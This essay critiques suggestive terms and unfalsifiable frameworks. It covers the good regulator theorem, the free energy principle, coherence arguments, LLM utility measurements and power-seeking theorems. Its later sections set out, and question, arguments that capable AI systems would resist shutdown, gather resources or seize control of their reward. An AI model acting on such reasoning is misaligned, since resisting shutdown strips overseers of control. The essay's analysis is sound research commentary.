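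Suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off at 21 or above. An observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 when it is off. These beliefs change in a reasonable way. If the room was at 19 or 20 with the heater on, it must be at 20 or 21 a minute later, so a sensor reading of 21 justifies the new belief that the room is at 21 or 22. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always attribute consistent beliefs of this kind to a good regulator, including the belief that its goal is currently met.

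This result comes closer than any of the others to justifying the word "every", but Virgo and colleagues point out that it also covers a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, and the observer does all the reasoning. They accept this and conclude that, contrary to Conant and Ashby, designers don't have to begin by building a model.

Wentworth and Richens got more substantial models by adding conditions, above all that the regulator might face many different tasks. A regulator with a single task may need only a rule for that task, but one that may face many tasks needs knowledge that serves all of them. Virgo and colleagues removed conditions and had to accept trivial models. Nobody has shown that every good regulator has a substantial model, and the disconnected switch and the doorstop are good reasons to think that nobody will.

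### Wishful mnemonics

The trouble with the word "model" is common in AI research, and researchers have long known about it. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Naming code after its purpose is good practice in ordinary programming, because the programmer already knows how to achieve that purpose. But nobody knew how to make a program understand anything. A researcher who called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND was therefore assuming what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and was likely to fool himself first.

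McDermott recommended calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding. He also allowed names that honestly describe what the code does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. Such a name would reveal the researcher's theory that understanding consists of finding intersections in networks of nodes, and people could ask whether that was plausible. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later used McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" to name one of the fallacies about AI that she identified, as *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

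Researchers still argue about such names, including "chain of thought", the usual term for the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kambhampati and colleagues call this term a wishful analogy and argue that talk of a model's "reasoning" has led even experts to overestimate AI systems and pursue questionable research. It is hard to know how much the words are to blame, since experts could also have overestimated these systems because their answers were often good.

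The alignment researcher Alex Turner applied McDermott's complaint to his own field in *Danger of suggestive terminology*. His list of suspect terms includes "agent", "optimal", "utility", "reward" and "power-seeking", the last of which comes from theorems he helped prove.

The term "reward" is a good example. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that a scoring procedure gives to a system's behaviour, and the training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. People sometimes argue that training makes AI systems maximise reward, so a very capable system will want reward and may seize control of whatever assigns it.

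If we call the number K instead of "reward", the argument begins with the fact that training makes behaviour more likely when a high K followed it in the past. It doesn't follow that a capable system will want K. The system may pursue K, but it may instead pursue finished tasks or its users' approval, or have habits that don't amount to a goal. The argument needs a further premise, that training tends to produce systems that pursue K itself, or something close enough to K to have the same dangerous consequences. That premise may well be true, but the word "reward" makes it easy to miss, because we usually call something a reward only if somebody wants it.

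Turner's critics answered him in the replies to *Dreams of AI alignment*, a version of the essay on the forum LessWrong. One defended a well-known argument by Ajeya Cotra that AI systems trained in this way might take over. He said the argument would still stand if you replaced "reward" with a neutral phrase about whatever had led to reinforcement. Turner thought that without the word, it would be harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals. They didn't settle the matter, but they were at least disagreeing about how training affects behaviour in new situations, which experiments can investigate.

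Other replies defended suggestive names in general. One reader argued that nobody has a satisfactory definition of agency yet, and that replacing "agent" with "system trained by reinforcement learning" would only hide the confusion, while a vaguer word can keep the question open. Others complained that long neutral phrases use up working memory and make thinking harder. Several preferred to ask the speaker for a concrete example and check the argument against it, or to wait until someone reasoned badly before objecting to a word. One said that by "expectation" he means a weighted average, and that he would rather not have to prove each time that he isn't attributing hopes to a machine.

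The history of the good regulator theorem partly supports these points. Wentworth, and Virgo and colleagues, set out to prove better theorems because the 1970 title expressed an interesting idea that the paper hadn't proved. A title such as *Needless Randomness Never Reduces the Entropy of an Outcome* would have been accurate but would probably have inspired nobody. Yet the original title also led people to believe for fifty years that somebody had already proved the interesting idea. A suggestive name can be a good reason to start looking for a theorem, but it isn't evidence that anyone has found one.

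### The neutral-name test

McDermott's advice works for theorems as well as for programs. We apply the neutral-name test by replacing every suggestive name in a result with a letter, keeping the definitions, and asking what has been proved. Anyone who wants to put a name back and draw conclusions from it has to show that what the letter stands for has the properties those conclusions need.

Here is what happens to the regulator theorems when the word "model" becomes the letter M.

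| Result | What remains | Does it exclude a regulator that ignores the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The regulator takes one fixed action, M(S), for each event S | No |
| Wentworth | The memory M has one value for each set of probabilities that the evidence can support | Yes, if the early evidence is informative |
| Richens and colleagues | Anyone who knows the agent's choices can calculate M, an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each state | Yes |
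| Virgo and colleagues | An observer can assign each state of the regulator a set M of possible states of the environment, and these sets change consistently | No |

Very little of the 1970 title's claim is left in the top row. A reader of that row alone would never conclude that the brain models its environment. The result of Richens and colleagues, however, is just as surprising without the words "world model", because it still shows that we can learn how an environment works by watching what a competent agent chooses to do in it.

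The result about FairBot is also still surprising when the program is renamed F, cooperation C and betrayal D. Two copies of F, each looking for a proof that the other will output C, both output C, so the friendly name wasn't responsible for the surprise. But the neutral version no longer contains anything about fairness. F will output D against a harmless program that always outputs C if that program's code is so convoluted that F can't find a proof. Anyone who calls F fair has to argue that a fair agent would behave this way.

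Replacing a suggestive word with a letter is most useful as a test when the conclusion people care about contains that word, as in "the brain must have a model" or "the system will want reward". It is less useful for words like "tree" and "ring", which have lost their everyday associations for mathematicians. Replacing those with letters would only make the work harder to read.

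## Descriptions that fit any behaviour

The free energy principle is a much broader successor to Conant and Ashby's 1970 idea that a good regulator must be a model. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed it since the mid-2000s, at first as a theory of the brain and later as a theory of anything that persists. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) presents it as an extension of the 1970 idea, in which any system that regulates itself against its environment must in some sense embody a model of that environment. Critics often object that the principle fits whatever a system does. The same objection applies to a well-known argument that advanced AI systems will maximise a utility function.

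### Surprisal, free energy and the Markov blanket

The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, so improbable observations have high surprisal. Entropy is average surprisal. Suppose a woman in a windowless office thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is raining, and a colleague walks in wearing a wet coat. If coats are wet 90 percent of the time when it rains and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't, the probability of a wet coat was 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Its surprisal is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. By Bayes' rule, she should now think the chance of rain is 0.18/0.26, or about 69 percent.

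Variational free energy adds a penalty for believing anything else:

F = −ln p(o) + D(q, p(s | o)).

Here o is the observation, s is its hidden cause (rain or no rain), q is what she believes about s, and D measures how far q is from the belief given by Bayes' rule. D is zero when the two beliefs match and positive otherwise. If she ignores the coat and sticks to 20 percent, D is about 0.52 and F is about 1.86. If she moves to 69 percent, F falls to 1.35, the lowest it can be for this observation. Statisticians use F because it is often easier to calculate than surprisal, and reducing it improves their estimates.

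Friston's principle extends this to things that have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. It requires a boundary between a thing and its surroundings, which Friston calls a Markov blanket. The blanket is a set of states. Once we know them, learning the thing's internal states gives us no further information about the external ones. A cell's membrane is the usual example. The blanket has sensory states, which the inside does not directly influence, and active states, which the outside does not directly influence. The thing must also be in a steady state, which means the probability of finding it in each condition stays the same over time, as with an animal whose temperature keeps fluctuating around 37 degrees.

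The argument is that random disturbances keep pushing the system away from its usual states, which by definition have low surprisal. If the system is still usually in the same states a year later, its own dynamics must on average have been carrying it back. These dynamics therefore tend to reduce surprisal, along with a circulating motion that leaves surprisal unchanged. Surprisal thus plays the same role as the potential in catastrophe theory. But Zeeman had to assume that a potential existed, whereas anyone can define surprisal from the system's long-run behaviour, almost regardless of what that behaviour is.

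The second step brings in beliefs. In the example of a brick shed, the walls are the blanket. Each wall temperature has a typical inside air temperature and a typical outside one. Pairing them gives a rule for estimating the outside temperature from the inside one. The principle lets us call this estimate a belief held by the air in the shed, and say that the air updates its belief when it changes. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) write in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that anything in such a steady state "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference".

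### Trouble in the derivation

The mathematics behind these steps had gaps. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that Friston and his co-authors had used definitions of a Markov blanket that are not equivalent. One says that inside and outside influence each other only through the boundary, while another says that the two are statistically independent once we know the boundary's present state. For each definition, Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy it but not the other.

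This can happen if the shed has a heating pipe in its wall. Suppose the pipe came on an hour ago and warmed the air on both sides. The bricks have since cooled, but the air is still warm. Someone who knows the wall's present temperature can still learn about the air outside by measuring the air inside, even though the two affect each other only through the wall.

They also gave a counterexample to the central "free energy lemma", which was supposed to show that the internal states alone encode a suitable belief. The lemma becomes true if the belief may also depend on the blanket states, but only trivially, because we can then define the belief as whatever Bayes' rule recommends, which would be relabelling. Another step was to infer that the belief must be correct because the gap D has zero slope, but a gap can be constant without being zero, as with a clock that is always ten minutes slow.

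Friston and colleagues, replying to an earlier version of the critique, accepted some of its observations but denied that any were fatal. They said the principle applies only to blankets that arise because certain parts of a system do not directly affect one another, and admitted that early papers had not made this explicit. They also accepted that the gap between the belief and the Bayesian answer can be arbitrarily large, and distinguished exact from approximate inference. That distinction is legitimate, but without a limit on the error, it is hard to see what would count as a system failing to infer its surroundings.

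Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the principle's assumptions on the simplest systems that could satisfy them, in which all influences are linear and weak. The required conditions held only for a very narrow range of settings. One condition was that the agent and its environment influence each other symmetrically, which poorly describes an organism that takes in food and puts out waste.

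They found that the principle reveals little about behaviour even where the conditions hold. It concerns the average direction of change over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state, regardless of how the system got there. In one of their examples, the system spirals towards a resting point while the average points away from it. They compare this to saying that animals on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, which helps little in predicting what a particular animal will do next.

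Defenders largely accepted these calculations. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agreed that some core papers seem to confuse the change in an average with the average change, but said that the principle doesn't depend on the confusion. They added that the principle leaves open whether systems really minimise free energy or whether we can merely describe them that way. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, conceded that the principle reveals little of interest about linear systems, which he considers uninteresting anyway, and conjectured that a version based on whole paths would do better. He may be right, but linear systems are where people can check the conditions exactly, so setting them aside makes the principle harder to assess.

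*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by someone who had worked with Friston, sets out to give the principle rigorous foundations. It describes the principle as a physicist's intuition that still lacked them when the thesis's author first studied it.

### Least action and the models that can fail

Friston responds to the complaint that nothing could refute his free energy principle by saying that nothing is supposed to. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call it almost tautological and compare it with the principle of least action in physics. That principle says that a moving body takes a path for which a quantity called the action, added up along the whole path, doesn't change when we alter the path very slightly. To predict where a ball will land, a physicist has to add the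 ball's mass and the strength of gravity, and if the ball lands somewhere else, we blame those additions. Friston and colleagues say that, in the same way, a researcher who commits to a specific model of how a system's observations arise has a theory that experiments can refute.

The comparison is partly fair, but physicists value the principle of least action for the particular laws they have stated with its help, such as those of gravity and electromagnetism, whose precise predictions came true. The free energy principle should be judged in the same way, by whether it leads to successful models that people would have been less likely to find without it.

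For *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues grew neurons from rat embryos in a dish with 64 electrodes and stimulated them with 32 inputs. Two hidden on-off signals controlled the inputs. Half of the inputs followed signal 1 with probability 75 percent and signal 2 with probability 25 percent, and the other half did the reverse. The task is like telling two voices apart at a party. Groups of neurons gradually came to respond to one signal or the other.

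The researchers fitted a model to the neurons' responses at the start of training. They used it to predict how the connections would change and how the neurons would respond afterwards, and the neurons behaved as predicted. Drugs that made the network more or less excitable disrupted learning, which matched what the model implies for a learner that starts with the wrong prior beliefs about the signals.

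This experiment could have contradicted the model's predictions, so its result is evidence, but for the model rather than the principle. Isomura and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that, for networks of this kind, variational free energy equals an ordinary cost function that the network's activity and connections both reduce. Someone who assumed such a cost function and never mentioned inference would have made the same predictions. This difficulty is common, and *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that some researchers doubt whether predictions from active inference, the account of action and perception built on the principle, differ enough from those of other theories to count as falsifiable.

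The Markov blanket is easier to test, as long as someone specifies in advance where it is. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated a chemical mixture in which spots grow, divide, compete for a nutrient and die. He treated the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge as the spot's blanket and measured how much information the inside still carried about the outside once the flow was known.

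Over about 96,000 observations of spots, taking account of the flow raised the dependence between inside and outside by about 73 percent. If the flow were a blanket, almost no dependence would have remained. The dependence rose because the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, and if we know that two numbers differ by 3, we can work out one from the other. Using the concentrations at the edge as the blanket lowered the dependence, but only by about a fifth.

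A band of the surrounding mixture about as thick as a spot's radius separated the inside of the spot from everything beyond the band. But when Pearson drew discs of the same size where there was no spot, an even thinner band separated their insides too, so the separation has nothing to do with being an organism. Pearson also calculated a free energy for the spots, which rose before each division and fell afterwards, consistent with the idea that the spots perform inference. But a crude measure of how far a spot's shape was from average rose and fell in almost exactly the same way.

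Pearson's equations lack the random noise that Friston's derivation assumes, and he does not claim that the spots have no blanket. A defender could look for a better blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many objections to blankets, such as those based on flames and organisms, come from treating blankets as fixed, and that moving blankets can handle such cases. This is a sensible improvement, but if we may keep redrawing the boundary until the condition holds, we learn little about the thing inside from finding a blanket.

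### Any policy maximises something

Utility theory has an even simpler version of the problem. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a choice is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Many writers on AI risk have argued that very capable systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this claim rules out no behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

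The construction takes one line. Take any policy, meaning a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation, and give each complete history h of the agent's actions and observations a utility:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h follows the policy, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy always gets 1, and no agent can get more. This works for a program that plays chess well, one that tries to lose, and a robot that only twitches. It also works for past behaviour. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, points out that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that record of behaviour above all others.

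Now suppose an agent will always pay a cent to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. It starts with A and 100 cents. After three trades it has A and 97 cents, and a trader can keep going until the money runs out. If utility attaches to what the agent has, and it made each trade because it preferred the result, then

u(A, 97) > u(C, 98) > u(B, 99) > u(A, 100).

So the agent would have to prefer A with 97 cents to A with 100 cents. If we assume it prefers more money to less, no utility function fits its choices, and the trader has exploited it.

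But we can also give a utility of 1 to histories in which the agent accepts every trade and 0 to all others. On this description the agent behaves perfectly and nobody has exploited it, just as nobody exploits a child who pays to ride a carousel and gets off where she got on. The trades are the same under both interpretations, and we can't use a theorem to determine which interpretation is right.

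### The coherence argument, premise by premise

The argument that Shah was criticising runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to choose dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Very capable AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.
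4. Systems of this kind pursue goals, and so they are likely to gather resources and resist being shut down.

Shah's objection concerns the move from step 3 to step 4. The twitching robot maximises a utility function too, and it has no use for resources. (Theorems about power-seeking offer a different route to a similar conclusion.)

Several people thought Shah's argument was correct but missed the point. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* calls it technically sound but says it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) defends the weaker claim in her title, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An agent that wants money for something else, and notices that it keeps paying to end up where it started, has a reason to change its behaviour.

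Other defenders restrict the utility function. They say the argument was always about agents that care about outcomes, such as having A or having money, and not about agents that prefer one exact sequence of actions. Even if utility could depend partly on history, such as how long the agent spends in each state, the construction with ones and zeros would still fail for most policies. These defenders expect the restriction to hold for AI systems because developers usually score them on results, such as whether a program runs, and a system that wasted its effort going round in circles would score badly.

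This reply gives the argument some content. But the argument now depends mostly on the restriction, and the evidence for the restriction comes from how developers train AI systems, not from any theorem about coherence. Like the argument about "reward", this one also needs the premise that a system trained to achieve results will care about them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the first premise instead. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he finds that none of the theorems people usually cite states the premise. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but the theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. The complete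 class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes two of the four axioms.

Completeness, one of these two axioms, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley illustrates what this excludes with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. She therefore has a gap in her preferences, and no utility function over these options can represent her.

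One argument against such gaps is that they can lose her money. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She might swap them for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and later swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley replies that she doesn't have to make the second swap. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she knows which trades are coming and can think ahead, this policy protects her from all such losses and never makes her act against her preferences.

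Some critics of Thornley replied that "coherence theorem" was only ever a loose name for results of the form "if you avoid this kind of mistake, we can describe you in that way". That is a fair point about the name, but the first premise still lacks a proof.

Thornley says that some agents don't maximise any utility function and Shah says that every agent does, but they mean different things by "utility function". Shah's only has to match what the agent does, while the one in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has to match all the agent's preferences between options. If the coherence argument uses "represent" in Shah's sense, its first premise is true only because there are no agents that we can't represent as maximising a utility function, so we learn nothing from step 3. If it uses the theorem's sense, we would learn a good deal about advanced AI systems from step 3, but nobody has proved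 the premise meant to support it.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

If we fix the options in advance, we can check whether a system's choices fit a utility function. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this with language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would account for the answers, allowing for some randomness in each choice.

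The attempt could easily have failed, because 500 utilities have to account for choices between 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes. If a model chose at random within every pair, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the one from A to B to C and back. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and made up less than 1 percent in the largest models. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. Some of the preferences were unpleasant. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued human lives differently depending on the country.

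Later critics questioned how much of this came from the method. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that the preferences about lives depended heavily on forcing the model to choose. When they let the model say it had no preference, it usually said so. Averaging over both orders can also mislead, because a model that always picks the option listed first will look indifferent.

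The low rate of cycles is harder to explain away, and it rules out random answering by the larger models. But it doesn't show that they pursue what they say they prefer. A program that always picked the longer of two descriptions would never produce a cycle, even though it wouldn't want anything. To connect the answers with goals, researchers would have to show that the same utilities predict what a model does when it has a task to carry out and something to gain.

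### The exclusion test

We can ask which possible observations a framework rules out. We have to be able to recognise such an observation if we saw it, and the framework has to rule it out as its users actually apply it, including any freedom they have to adjust it afterwards. If no observation meets these conditions, we learn nothing about a system from the framework's success in describing it, because the framework would have described any other system equally well.

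The answer often changes when somebody adds a single assumption.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| An agent maximises some utility function over histories | Nothing |
| An agent maximises a utility function over what it has, and prefers more money to less | Paying to go from A to B to C and back to A |
| A spot has a Markov blanket somewhere | Nothing, if we may keep looking for a better one |
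| The flow across a spot's edge is its Markov blanket | The dependence that Pearson found |
| A language model's choices among 500 outcomes fit a utility function | Frequent cycles |

In AI alignment, the mistake to look for is arguing from the weak claim to the strong one, as in "Any rational agent maximises utility, so this one will resist being shut down." The first half can't be refuted because it excludes no behaviour, so it can't support the second half. A claim that passes the test by ruling something out may still turn out to be false, as the one about flow did, or may rule out only things that nobody expected.

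Failing this test is not a fault in mathematics that makes no claim about the world, or in a tool. A programmer who gives a delivery robot a utility function, with points for parcels and penalties for collisions, is using utility theory to specify what she wants, not to claim a discovery about robots. The function is useful if the robot then does what she wants. Friston's principle could likewise be a good way to come up with models even if no experiment can refute the principle itself.

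The hardest case is an identity from evolutionary biology that George Price published in 1970. If w is the number of offspring a parent has, z is the parent's height and d is its offspring's average height minus its own, then the change in average height from one generation to the next is Cov(w, z)/W + E(wd)/W, where W is the average of w, Cov is the covariance and E is the average over parents. Suppose two plants are 10 cm tall and have one offspring each, two are 20 cm tall and have three each, and all the offspring are 1 cm shorter than their parents. The first term is 5/2 = 2.5 and the second is −1, so average height rises by 1.5 cm, from 15 to 16.5. The equation would also hold if the short plants had more offspring, or if height had no effect, because it follows from the definition of an average. Matthijs van Veelen and other critics have argued that it therefore can't predict or explain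 anything by itself. Yet many biologists find it very useful because it separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect inheritance. Price and W. D. Hamilton also used it to divide selection into a part within groups and a part between them. The equation helps biologists organise measurements and notice when an argument has left out one of the terms, but they still have to do an experiment to show that being tall helped these plants reproduce.

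## Correct theorems about systems unlike the real one

A theorem with definite consequences can also mislead if people apply it to systems that don't meet its conditions. One of the best-known cases in AI is *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about simple neural networks that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published in 1969. The proofs were sound, but many readers used them to judge networks that the proofs didn't cover.

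### Perceptrons

A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced it in the late 1950s, with a rule for learning the weights from examples. The rule always finds suitable weights if any exist.

For some simple tasks, no choice of weights and threshold works. One is XOR, where the answer should be "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron for this task has two weights, u and v, and a threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0. With only one input on, the answer must be "yes", so u and v are each greater than t. Then u + v is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on.

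Minsky and Papert proved much more than this. In their version, each unit in a fixed first layer takes input from only some of a picture's points, and a perceptron weights the units' outputs. They asked whether such a machine could compute parity, which means determining whether the number of lit points is odd. XOR is parity with two points. They proved that for a picture with n points, at least one unit would need input from all n.

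Their argument uses symmetry. Parity doesn't depend on which points are lit, so we can average the machine's total over every rearrangement of the points and still get the right answers. The average depends only on k, the number of lit points. If no unit depends on more than m points, this average is a polynomial in k of degree at most m. As k goes from 0 to n, the correct answer changes n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree m can cross it at most m times, so m must be at least n.

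Adding another layer of adjustable units makes XOR easy. One unit turns on if at least one input is on, another turns on if both are, and a third turns on if the first is on and the second is off. People already knew this in 1969, but nobody had a good general method for training several layers. Minsky and Papert made the "intuitive judgment" that extending their study to more layers would be "sterile", and described confirming or rejecting this as an important research problem. It was a guess, but it appeared in a book full of theorems, and readers often gave it the same authority as the theorems. The guess turned out to be badly wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method for training networks with several layers, which learned XOR among other things.

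*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, argues that popular histories oversimplify when they say, as they often do, that the book killed research on neural networks. In his account, the book did less to cause the loss of interest than to give a respectable reason for it. Researchers knew about the limits of single-layer machines before 1969, and some leading groups had already moved to other work because they couldn't train more layers. Research on programs that manipulated symbols was competing for the same money and seemed more promising. Some neural-network research also continued through the 1970s.

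### Why most goals favour staying on

A theorem about AI alignment has a similar history. Many people who worry about advanced AI argue for instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because both help it achieve the goal. Alex Turner, who later criticised terms such as "reward" and "power-seeking", set out to prove a version of this idea. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) considers an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in, each state has a reward, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as possible.

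Suppose a warehouse robot can let the staff switch it off, or stay on and settle permanently in either the north hall or the south hall. Only long-run reward counts, so the robot will choose whichever of the three end states has the highest reward. If we draw the three rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest. Two of the three require staying on, so staying on is optimal two times in three.

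The result depends on the robot's patience. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the work, gives an example with the same structure. An agent that cares only about its next step compares the reward for stopping now with the reward for the intermediate state, and each is higher half the time.

The independent draws are not essential. Take any three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, and list every way of assigning them.

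| Off | North hall | South hall | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for either hall turns a row that favours switching off into one that favours staying on. Doing this to the top two rows gives four different rows, so twice as many rows favour staying on as switching off.

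The general theorem uses the same kind of swap. Suppose the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with different states in the same arrangement. Swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set, and different reward functions remain different after the swap. So at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as the smaller one. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so reaching the larger set usually involves avoiding shutdown.

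Turner and colleagues define power as the reward an agent can expect on average, over many possible goals, if it acts as well as possible. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with one end state available can expect 1/2, one with two can expect 2/3, and one with three 3/4. This definition does not by itself imply that optimal agents seek power. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals because it is a detour for most of them.

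### Retargetable agents

Real AI systems rarely act optimally, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that they do. Its theorem concerns procedures whose choices depend on adjustable settings, such as a training method that takes a reward function and produces an agent. Suppose that for every setting that leads to outcome A, we can rearrange the setting in n ways that lead to outcomes in a set B instead, without ever reaching the same new setting twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses A, because changing its settings doesn't change its choice.

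Turner and Tadepalli apply this to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game has far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it, so a program that could reach any screen and finished on the one with the highest reward would usually leave the room. In their example, an early learning algorithm called DQN never found the way out, so no choice of reward could make it leave. A later one, Go-Explore, explores much better. They speculate that training methods will become easier to retarget as they improve, and that the resulting agents will therefore tend to seek power.

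The first half of this is plausible because a useful training method has to work for many tasks. But a method that can produce agents with many different goals needn't produce each kind equally often, just as a car that can drive to any address usually goes where its driver wants.

The neutral-name test also helps here. A program that chooses among the robot's three end states by rolling a die has a two-in-three chance of staying on, whatever its settings, so it satisfies the theorem. It "tends to seek power" in the sense of the paper's title, even though it isn't seeking anything.

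### From "most goals" to real agents

"Most" in these theorems refers to a count of the arrangements of the rewards, which gives a probability only if every arrangement is equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and point out elsewhere that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. If the warehouse's engineers give the highest reward to "off" nine times in ten, and the robot pursues that reward, it will stay on only one time in ten.

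The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the robot has an indicator lamp that can be any of four colours after shutdown, and we count each colour as a separate end state. There are now six end states, and staying on is optimal only two times in six, although we would not expect the lamp to make the robot safer.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this objection with an example called Dreamland. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One answer is to accept this, in which case engineers can make agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. The other is that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and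 value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but it depends on a claim about what agents care about rather than on counting states.

A defender could reply that many goals do distinguish between more outcomes when the agent is running. If a robot's goal is to deliver parcels, it matters which parcels it can still deliver, but the colour of its lamp doesn't matter. This reply is sensible, but it replaces the neutral count with an assumption about goals.

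Thorstad, a philosopher, also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He finds money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will take resources from others, and they write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

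He also objects that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent. Someone who values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if we swapped the numbers. That doesn't mean this person is lucky not to be a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make them luckier.

This is a good objection to the counting argument, but Thorstad's own optimism needs evidence too. He argues that advanced systems will understand human values well enough to avoid gross mistakes, and reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. Its answer is weak evidence about how a system will act when it has a task and the means to carry it out, and a system can understand human values without sharing them.

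In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to connect the theorem to training. Training rewards an agent only in the situations it meets, so many goals fit the training equally well and differ only in new situations. If the agent is equally likely to learn any of these goals, it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

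The difficulty is again the assumption that each goal is equally likely. An image classifier that chose at random among all the rules that fit its training photographs would do no better than chance on new photographs. Real classifiers do much better, so training must favour some rules over others. Training may favour goals that lead an agent to resist shutdown, but we would have to study trained agents to find out.

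*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a partial defence against *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the critique. Tarsney drops the assumption that agents maximise a sum of rewards over time and lets them value final outcomes in any way. He concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, if one option leads to A or B and another to C or D, we can't rank them this way because neither set of outcomes contains the other.

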